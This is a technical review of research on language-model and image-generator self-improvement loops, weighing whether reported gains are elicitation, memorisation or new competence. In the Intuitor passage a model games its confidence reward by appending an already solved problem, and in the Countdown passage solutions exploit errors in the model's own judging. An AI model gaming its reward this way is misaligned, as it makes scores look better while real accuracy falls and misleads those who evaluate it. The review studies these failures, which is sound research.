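Every training answer was correct, but training on the second kind made the model much worse. The teacher can be brief and confident because it has the solution. When the student copies that style without the solution, it has fewer chances to notice a mistake and try another approach.

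SDPO had a similar effect when its teacher saw the full solution. The same model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. It fell less when the teacher saw a shorter solution with the reasoning removed. The training set had about 17,000 mathematics problems, so a shortage of problems doesn't explain the fall.

This could also explain why SDPO does well on chemistry, where the test questions closely resemble the training questions. If a model can already approach a question correctly, expressing less doubt does little harm. Competition mathematics more often requires abandoning an approach that isn't working.

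Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment changed both the length of the answers and the amount of doubt, so it can't show which mattered more. Zhang and colleagues also found that the account is incomplete. The same references helped when the student trained with thinking off but did harm when it trained with thinking on. The teacher discouraged words such as "wait" in both cases, so that alone can't explain the difference. When they reduced the pressure on those words, the student used them about as often as before.

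On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) can harm thinking models, but the cause is less well established. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that OPSD lowered scores in several model families. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, describes relative losses of up to 17% in thinking models from information that helped instruction-tuned models. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found improvements only under narrow conditions.

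### Elicitation, supplied information or memorisation

OPSD's mathematics gains are mostly elicitation. For Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the base model had never solved in four attempts with thinking off. The base model already solved those problems 62% of the time with thinking on, so the gains are weak evidence of new competence.

SDPO's coding gains are mostly memorisation, since they disappear on new problems. Its science gains carry over to new questions in the same subject, so memorisation doesn't explain them. The teacher saw only the model's own correct answers, and GRPO reached similar scores with one bit of feedback per answer, so it is more likely that training elicited scientific knowledge the model already had than that it added new knowledge. The many-attempts test can't show which happened, because four guesses would cover every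 option.

The base-nine and compass gains reflect learning from supplied information. Some of the improvement from a stronger model's critiques or actions probably does too, although those experiments don't separate such learning from elicitation.

The best candidate for new competence comes from a separate experiment in which Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on one hard programming problem at a time. After each batch of 16 attempts, they updated the model using the error messages, even if every attempt had failed. On one problem, SDPO found a solution after 321 attempts, while the base model found none in 2,750. The error messages came from outside the model, but they didn't contain the solution, and the model had to work out how to use them.

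This is still only one problem. The researchers drew 2,944 independent attempts from the base model for this comparison, and even if all of them failed, its success rate could be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the base model would have about a 28% chance of solving the problem within 321 attempts. The researchers ran SDPO five times on each problem, and even without any learning, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of five such runs succeeded. Several thousand more attempts by the base model, and a count of the successful SDPO runs, would make the case for new competence much easier to judge.

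## Testing gains from self-critique

Someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it back in. Self-critique, like sharpening, relies on a language model similarly being better at checking its own answers than at producing them.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this advantage formally. Let J(f) be the average score of answers from a generator f. A verifier g rates each answer, and a rule w turns the rating into a weight, such as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Multiplying f's probabilities by these weights and rescaling them gives a new distribution, f[w(g)]. The generation–verification gap is

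gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap is how much the model could gain by filtering its own answers, before any training. A relative version of the gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, each with a 20% chance of being right. A selector judges every answer and picks one at random from those it accepts, or from all ten if it accepts none. In the table, the selector is equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

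| Selector's accuracy on each answer | Chance that the final answer is right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.3% | −5.7 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 36.6% | +16.6 |
| 90% | 66.0% | +46.0 |
| 100% | 89.3% | +69.3 |

Even a perfect selector can reach only 89.3%, because all ten answers are wrong 10.7% of the time. A selector's accuracy can also be misleading, since one that rejects every answer judges about 80% of them correctly but gains nothing. The example also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that makes a mistake because of a false belief will probably miss the same mistake when checking.

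Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question and had models judge them by several methods. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method, though they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of compute used in pretraining.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including one that answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On four-by-four sudoku, filtering added 17.0 points to the 72-billion-parameter model's 8.8% accuracy but did nothing for the 7-billion-parameter model. A simple program can check a sudoku grid, but the smaller model apparently couldn't. There may therefore be no gap even on a task that is easy to check in principle.

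When Song and colleagues trained models repeatedly on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format.

### Choosing, revising and rewarding

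A critic that chooses among finished answers can't add one that the model didn't write, so the gain is elicitation for the whole system, as with Strozzi's program critic. Its accuracy should lie between that of a random choice and the coverage of the same set of answers. It should also beat a majority vote, which needs no critic.

Revision gives the model another chance to answer, so the base model should get as many fresh attempts as the revision procedure used. If a fresh attempt solves 20% of the problems that the model just failed, a revision that fixes 18% of them gives no evidence that criticism helped. Testers also need to count the correct answers that revision makes wrong.

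If the critic supplies the training reward, testers should first compare a single attempt by the trained model with the answer the same critic picks from several base model attempts. If the trained model scores no higher, this suggests that training only taught it to produce in one attempt what the critic would have selected. A higher score means that something else improved, and testers then need to give the base model many attempts to see whether training elicited an ability it already had.

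### Correcting finished answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school arithmetic had fallen from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. On five-option commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

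Earlier researchers had reported gains on such tests, but they had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the commonsense questions. Randomly guessing among the options not yet tried would have reached about 88% in two rounds, so the gain is weak evidence that self-criticism helped.

Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school arithmetic problems. The debate used nine responses in total and reached 83.0% accuracy, which was better than a single answer but worse than the 88.2% from a majority vote over nine independent responses.

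*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) started with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful corrections, as in STaR, made the drop slightly larger.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct answer on the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the base model's. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts and adds a bonus for improving between them. Without these measures, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it.

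After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Most of this 15.6-point swing came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which revision fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Kumar and colleagues also found that dividing a sampling budget between first attempts and revisions could produce better results than using it all on first attempts, so the trained model's revisions helped more than retries. This is still compatible with elicitation. The reward during training came from reference answers, although the model didn't see them when tested.

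Models still can't reliably correct finished answers without an outside signal, according to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Tsui that adding the word "Wait" can get models to correct errors they would otherwise leave in place. If one word is enough, the models already had the ability to correct those errors. However, inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy in the Qwen3 experiment described earlier.

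*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on difficult arithmetic problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. But the DeepSeek model had 94% accuracy on 500 problems, so it made only about 30 errors, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A Claude model detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, which suggests that some corrections came from solving the problem again.

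DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work through rewards based on an answer key, so this doesn't show that a model can learn to correct itself from its own judgments of its answers.

### Training on a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses a vote among the model's own answers in place of an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model write 64 answers to each test question, treated the most common one as correct, and trained the model on 32 of the 64 with GRPO. The model trained on the test questions but never saw the correct answers.

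Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell slightly on graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Some of the improvement probably came from finishing answers properly. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a smaller Qwen model's answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624. Its accuracy rose by 45.4 points on those problems but by only 16.8 on the hardest.

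The trained model also beat the base model's own vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, report that a vote over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%, while single answers after TTRL averaged 68.1%. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches Zuo and colleagues' result on AMC, another US competition.)

### How a model can rise above its own vote

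If training only reinforced the first vote on each problem, a single answer could at best match that vote. It can do better only if some of the votes change during training, which is possible because TTRL takes a new vote at every step and all the problems share the same weights.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. The first vote will usually reward the wrong answer. If practice on other problems makes the model's arithmetic more careful, the right answer might rise to 40% and the wrong one fall to 25%. Later votes would then usually reward the right answer, provided the improvement comes before training on the problem itself has entrenched the wrong one.

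Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer, wrong answers that differ from it still correctly get no reward. On AIME 2024, the vote initially chose the right answer for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the base model was right only 12.9% of the time, so withholding every reward would have been correct about 87% of the time. If 16 out of 100 answers agree on a wrong number, 10 are right, and 74 are scattered wrong answers, the vote correctly withholds reward from the 74. But GRPO gives the popular wrong answer an advantage of +2.29 and the right answer −0.44, the same as the scattered ones, so training makes the model worse on that problem. Correctly withheld rewards can limit the damage, but any improvement has to come from spillover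 from other problems and from later votes.

Single-problem experiments support this account. He and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen3 model for confidence on one problem at a time. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that was right or wrong. They also trained it separately on six problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The training could hardly have taught it correct solutions to those two, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to solve them.

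The gain from TTRL looks mostly like elicitation, though only a problem-by-problem comparison with the same base model could confirm this. He and colleagues argue that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems, but beating a vote doesn't establish that, because a vote can miss an answer that the model often gives. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a Qwen base model of similar size solved 23 of 30 AIME 2024 problems (77%) when given many attempts, far above TTRL's 40.2%.

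### When agreement replaces correctness

With longer training, agreement can keep rising while accuracy falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, training with the vote worked at least as well as training with the answer key, but then accuracy declined. Changing the settings mostly affected when the decline began. Even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

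Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led the model to converge on wrong answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers and all problems share one parameter.

With N problems, each problem's own preference receives only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameter collects signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of individual answers and gives a shared bias, such as a preference for one number, more time to grow. With three votes per problem, the bias can grow while the probability of each answer is between about 21% and 79%. It takes over once N exceeds roughly

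N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding didn't test this on a full language model, but the theory explains why a loop might work on 100 problems and fail on 10,000.

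With an outside check, a self-improvement loop can avoid relying on the model's judgement alone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to correct common wrong answers before the loop rewards them.

### Training on confidence

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards a model for being confident. For an answer of T tokens, its reward is

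self-certainty = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where U gives every possible next token the same probability. The reward is higher when the model's predictions are further from uniform. GRPO then favours the most confident answers in each group.

After training on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B scored as follows:

| Test | Base model | GRPO with answer key | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
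| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting program output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Programming scores rose even though the training problems were all mathematics. But these are one-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the ability was new. A smaller Qwen model, which at first responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It can't have learned arithmetic from scratch through confidence scores, so most of that gain must have come from eliciting what it already knew.

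Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the base model. Around step 100, the trained model began adding an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. Updating the scoring copy along with the model avoided this in their run. In He and colleagues' tests, self-certainty declined more gradually than most of the other confidence rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, while rewarding low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) produced repetition.

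### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's judgement to label a whole dataset, for example by marking proposed solutions true or false. Their method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
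3. Fix contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true.
4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score, and occasionally if it doesn't. Repeat, accepting fewer bad changes as the search goes on.
5. Fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The score is α times the sum of each label's log probability given all the other labels, minus the number of contradictions. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

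Llama models trained on these labels judged arithmetic solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On judging whether claims were true, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, models trained on these labels reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming.

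One test of the method's limits used an arbitrary, invented preference for poems containing the word "sun". The model was asked to label the better poem in each pair and did no better than chance, because it didn't already have this preference and the task description didn't mention it. This is good evidence that the method elicits concepts the model already has.

Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, however. When the researchers removed the contradiction check from the comparison of responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that all the unsupervised methods it studied performed worse when the data had a prominent feature unrelated to truth. It warns that earlier results on idealised datasets may have been too optimistic.

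### Whether a loop can train its own critic

If the self-improvement loop also improved the critic, the generator could keep learning after it had caught up with the original critic. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator. The critic would therefore have to improve fast enough to stay ahead, but it did not do so in their repeated training.

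He et al. report a more hopeful result on Countdown number puzzles. The model wrote solutions and then judged them using a separate prompt that told it to check the numbers and calculate the result. Around training step 200, its judgements became less accurate as its solutions exploited errors in the judging. The accuracy of the judgements then recovered and stabilised above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's accuracy on the puzzles rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

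This shows that a model can learn from its own verdicts when it checks reasonably well, but not that the critic improved. If the share of correct solutions rose from 30% to 60%, a critic that accepted everything would appear to improve just as much. Intuitor's confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better after training, but Zhao and colleagues measured this on each model's own answers, which training had changed.

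A better test would have every checkpoint judge the same set of answers, including convincing wrong ones, with the same time and tools. If later checkpoints judged them more accurately, the critic would have improved. Researchers could then put the later critic into the loop and see whether the generator got past its earlier plateau.

A critic can learn from outside verdicts, as Strozzi showed with a program interpreter. Whether it can improve from its own verdicts alone is less clear, because training on them can reinforce its mistakes. Longer checking could help if the model then learned to reach the same verdicts with less checking, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its search. This could extend what the model can do without giving it new facts, but none of these experiments has yet shown that.

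## Applying the tests to image generators

Most of the evidence so far comes from text models. Developers also train image generators on their own outputs, and the same tests apply because a tester can run a prompt as many times as they like. Pictures also make it easier to see how a base model failed.

### How noise becomes an image

Diffusion and flow models learn to undo the gradual addition of noise. During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε, for example as xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in the mixture, and a flow model learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. If a pixel is 0.2 in the image and 1.0 in the noise, the halfway mixture is 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8, so moving back by half of 0.8 recovers 0.2. To make a new image,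 the program starts with pure noise and moves backwards in small steps, usually a few dozen, with a new prediction at each step. A single jump would give a blurred image, because many images could lie behind the same noise and the early predictions point to their average. A text prompt steers the predictions towards images that match it. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise together fix the image, so each new draw of noise is a new attempt.

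### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model can acquire an ability some time before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. They then prompted the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The prompts were lists of numbers that gave the colour and size.

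To follow the learning, the researchers plotted each model's progress in a "concept space" with one axis for each concept. Separately trained classifiers judged the colour and size of the images that a model drew for the "small blue" prompt. The shares of images with the right colour and the right size gave the model's position on the two axes. When the difference in size was more conspicuous than the difference in colour, the model first moved towards small red circles, a class in its training data, and then turned sharply towards small blue ones.

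Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already vary colour and size separately at the moment of the turn. They tested this by applying two interventions to checkpoints from throughout training. In the first, they added the component for "blue" to the network's internal activations. In the second, which they call overprompting, they requested a stronger blue than usual, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

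With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. With either intervention, all five did so from about step 6,000. The same interventions failed on earlier checkpoints, so they were not supplying the ability themselves. A similar gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. When Park and colleagues used ordinary prompts, a model that had seen no women with hats in training kept drawing women without hats for two million steps. When they intervened on its activations, it began drawing women with hats at around 500,000 steps.

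These models were still in their original training, but the result is relevant to judging self-improvement loops. If a loop had started from step 6,000 of a run that didn't respond to ordinary prompts, the base model might have failed hundreds of attempts, and the loop's gain would have looked like new competence. A tester who also tried prompting with a stronger blue would have recognised the gain as elicitation.

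Image generators can recombine familiar colours and sizes more easily than they can go beyond them. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models were right 96.8% of the time on unseen radii within that range but only 51.5% of the time outside it, and they failed at 27 pixels and above. Eight times as much training data made no clear difference. For combining skills such as colour and shape, training on more distinct combinations helped more than training on more images of each. Teaching such a model to draw circles with a 30-pixel radius would therefore be a better candidate for creating new competence than teaching it an unseen pairing of a known colour and size, though testers should still try stronger prompts first.

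### Training a generator on its own images

The simplest loop, which trains a generator on its own images without checking them, makes the generator worse. Samplers tend to overproduce typical images. If 10% of real bird photographs show a bird in flight, the sampler might produce only 7%. A model trained on those images learns the 7% rate, and its sampler then produces even fewer. Over many rounds, variety falls and small flaws accumulate.

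Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, found a way to use this decline to improve a model:

1. Generate a set of images with the base model, whose weights are θᵣ.
2. Briefly fine-tune the model on those images, which gives worse weights θₛ.
3. Move the base weights in the opposite direction:

θ_Neon = θᵣ − w(θₛ − θᵣ) = (1 + w)θᵣ − wθₛ

The positive number w sets how far to move. If fine-tuning lowers a weight from 2.00 to 1.98 and w is 1.5, Neon instead raises it to 2.03.

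A small step of this kind changes the model's error on real images by about w·α·s, where α is the size of the fine-tuning step and s measures how well the direction that fits the model's own images agrees with the direction that fits real ones. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that s is negative for a good enough model whose sampler favours typical images, so the error falls. A further term grows with w², so too large a step increases the error. If the sampler favoured unusual images instead, s would be positive and Neon would make the model worse.

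Alemohammad and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a vision network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Neon improved the FID of a generator called xAR-L from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36% extra training compute. The FID of a diffusion model of faces improved from 2.39 to 1.12 with 0.85% extra. The direction of the decline seems to be specific to what generators get wrong, since FID didn't improve when they fine-tuned a model on corrupted real photographs and reversed that change.

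Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, made the bad examples worse on purpose. They worked with generators that turn noise z into an image in one step. Around any particular z, the image is approximately J·z + b, where J is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of J give the strength of the image's response to independent directions in the noise, with the strongest first. The method transfers a share α of the squared strength of the weaker directions to the strongest one:

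σ̃₁² = σ₁² + α(σ₂² + σ₃² + …), and σ̃ₖ² = (1 − α)σₖ² for the rest

The modification exaggerates the distortions in the model's images and makes them more alike. Fine-tuning on the modified images and then reversing the change improved the FID of a generator called IMM from 8.34 to 6.25, while ordinary Neon reached 7.32. On four other generators, the advantage over ordinary Neon was only 0.04 to 0.20 points. Fine-tuning always took less than 1% of the original training compute, not counting the compute used to make the modified images.

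### Whether a better quality score is a new ability

A lower FID is weak evidence of a new ability, because it compares whole collections of images and contains no task that a model passes or fails. In Alemohammad and colleagues' tests, Neon lowered precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones. It raised recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, and recall peaked near the setting with the best FID. So the model drew neglected kinds of image more often, and more of its individual images were poor. This is reweighting in the opposite direction from sharpening. (The modified images of Batsell and colleagues may avoid the trade-off, since two measures that are less sensitive to outliers held steady or improved.)

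Higher recall could still come partly from kinds of image that the base model never generated. To find out, testers could collect real images that resemble nothing in a very large sample from the base model, and see whether the new model generates anything like them.

Real images entered the process only through FID, which the researchers used to choose w and other settings. Choosing these settings, like choosing a checkpoint, adds too few bits to teach a model what a new kind of object looks like. Most of the improvement must have come from knowledge already in the weights, so it looks like elicitation.

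### Reinforcement learning, one skill at a time

Flow-GRPO applies the GRPO method to flow models. GRPO requires the probability of each output, so Flow-GRPO adds a little random noise at every step during training. The model generates 24 images for each prompt, and an object detector supplies the rewards. This raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions.

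In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) broke this gain down by skill. They generated 32 images with each model for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which Flow-GRPO had used in training. An image passed only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object, a stricter rule than GenEval's own.

| Skill | One attempt, base | One attempt, trained | 32 attempts, base | 32 attempts, trained | Base attempts needed to match one trained attempt |
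|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% | 5 |
| Colours on the right objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% | More than 32 |
| All prompts | 51% | 91% | 92% | 99% | 31 |

For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the gain is elicitation at a budget of 32 attempts. The base model had already solved 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills at least once, so only six prompts could have shown new competence. The overall figure of 31 attempts is misleading because no individual skill has a figure close to it.

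The results differed for spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 relation prompts, while the trained model succeeded in 93% of its attempts on those 31. Using the detector from training to pick the best of eight base-model images would recover about 90% of the gain from training on the other five skills, but only 41% on relations.

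To check those 31 failures more thoroughly, Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for each relation prompt with the base model. It solved 20 of the 31 at least once, and 56 of its 3,968 attempts at the 31 prompts (1.4%) succeeded. With a budget of 128 attempts, those 20 prompts therefore count as elicitation rather than creation. The other 11 still count as creation, and the trained model solved them in 92% of its attempts. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the base model solved only 89% of the relation prompts, fewer than the trained model solved with one attempt.

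A model trained with Flow-GRPO to write text in images showed signs of both elicitation and new competence. On 200 prompts that each asked for a quoted phrase, training raised success with one attempt from 19% to 64%, a rate the base model could reach with 12 attempts. But the trained model also wrote 37 of the 42 phrases that the base model never wrote correctly in 32 attempts. Coverage rose most for the longest phrases.

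### A fault that many prompts share

Zhang and Liu explain the difference by asking whether prompts fail for the same reason. Within a single prompt, training can only reinforce the better images in the group. A flow model also can't widen its search when every image fails, because it controls only the centre of each random step and the amount of noise stays fixed. In contrast, training can make a language model's choices more random.

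Across prompts, the weights are shared. If a training step on prompt c raises its average reward J(c), the effect on a series of steps τ′ that leads to a correct image for another prompt c′ is roughly

change in log P(τ′ | c′) ≈ η · ∇log P(τ′ | c′) · ∇J(c)

where η is the learning rate and ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. The product is positive when the same change to the weights helps both prompts. If the base model tends to arrange objects in its own way whatever the prompt requests, learning to put a cup to the left of an umbrella should also help with a dog and a tie. This is the spillover that the simple reweighting formula leaves out, and it resembles GPT-J's progress from short sums to longer ones.

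On this account, a loop can solve prompts that the base model never solved if many prompts share the fault, the model sometimes succeeds on some of them, and those prompts make up enough of the training. Prompts about relations met all three conditions. They made up 41% of the training prompts, and the base model succeeded on 16% of its attempts at them.

The 31 unsolved relation prompts seem to share a fault. When asked for "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Over 128 attempts at each prompt, it drew both objects in 28% of its images but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

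Some colour prompts failed for reasons specific to the prompt. The base model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear, and training with Flow-GRPO did not change this. A version trained without the penalty for drifting from the base model drew the animal in all 32 attempts, but all its images had the same pale background, and it did worse than the base model on ten other prompts.

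Zhang and Liu give most weight to another comparison. Relation prompts ended up with similar success rates regardless of how often the base model had solved them. Those it had never solved reached 93%, and those it had solved in 9 to 16 of 32 attempts reached 95%. For the other skills, the corresponding rates were 31% and 93%.

The similar end points for relations don't by themselves rule out strong reweighting. Going from 1.4% to 93% multiplies the odds of success by about 930. The same factor would take a prompt from 39% to 99.8%, not far above the observed 95%. Treating each prompt separately makes it harder to explain why relations gained so much more than other skills. Among prompts that the base model had solved once or twice in 32 attempts, relation prompts reached 91% and the others only 44%. That supports a shared cause, although Zhang and Liu did not directly measure whether the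 updates for different relation prompts point in the same direction.

The base model may not have had the skill at all. When it drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 21% of the time for both "left of" and "right of". A model that ignored the word would also satisfy both requests equally often. (The rates for "above" and "below" were 62% and 45%, a difference that could come from the words or from the choice of objects.) If the base model was ignoring "left" and "right", its successes were luck, like guessed answers in mathematics, and solving a prompt once in 128 attempts is weak evidence of skill. One could test this by keeping the starting noise, changing "left" to "right" in the prompt, and checking whether the objects swap sides.

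### When the new successes appear

Zhang and Liu also trained their own version on relation prompts, using 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object and keeping the other 20 for testing. After 26,000 training images, the model had improved only as much as the base model would with one or two extra attempts, and it did barely better on prompts the base model had never solved. After 78,000 images, it succeeded in 45% of its attempts at those prompts when it had trained on both objects, but only 14% when it had trained on neither.

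So the early gain was elicitation, and the first part of it did not predict what came later. The model learned the meaning of "left of" in stages, starting with familiar objects. Whether it had trained on a particular prompt made no measurable difference, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. Another 17,000 images brought no further progress. These figures come from a single training run on one graphics card.

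### Counting with human judges

The detector that judged these images also supplied the training reward, so training may have taught the model to produce images that this detector scores highly. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the same two models on 398 new prompts, with other automatic judges and three human judges.

On prompts that didn't ask for a position, a person found a correct image among the base model's first three 76.2% of the time, and a single image from the trained model was correct 75.9% of the time. On the 79 prompts that did ask for one, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model only 51.9% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time. This confirms Zhang and Liu's main contrast without relying on their detector.

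In practice, someone or something has to choose among the base images. Bhatnagar had a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, choose the best of 16 base images for each prompt. Different judges then compared that choice with one trained image:

| Judge | Best of 16 base images correct | One trained image correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |
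| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |

All three judged the same images. The detector roughly doubled the gap that people saw, and the vision-language model removed it.

The detector accepted 89.7% of the correct trained images but only 78.9% of the correct base images, so it was biased against the base model. The difference was largest on prompts with colours. The vision-language model accepted 34.7% of the wrong base images but only 18.8% of the wrong trained ones, which favoured the base model. A similar model had already picked each of those base images from 16 candidates, so the remaining mistakes were often ones that such models overlook. A comparison between training and selection that relies on one automatic judge can therefore favour either method, depending on the judge.

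Bhatnagar also looked for prompts that only one model could solve. With up to 128 attempts each, the trained model alone solved 20 and the base model alone solved 3, which rose to 5 after the judges agreed on rules for doubtful colours and counts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of the 20 prompts it had missed. Eight of the remaining ten specified both a position and unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

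For half of the 20 prompts, training made a very rare success common. The other half are still candidates for new competence, though the base model's success rate on them could be as high as about 0.3%. The base model may also have solved more of these prompts than the count shows, because people checked only the images that the automatic judges had accepted.

In one experiment, the two models took turns generating each image, using 33 prompts with a large gain. When the trained model carried out the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model did the rest, 89% of the gain remained. When the base model went first, only 30% remained. Most of the gain therefore arises in the early steps, which set the broad layout of an image, and the base model could finish the picture once the layout was right. This fits the idea that training mainly corrected the arrangement of objects.

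### When the base model overtakes

Wang and Ying (2026) found in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* that the trained model can score lower than the base model when both get enough attempts. They tested the same base model and several trained versions on GenEval2, a set of 800 harder prompts, with up to 128 images per prompt. The scores below are the best image's score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

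| Images per prompt | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
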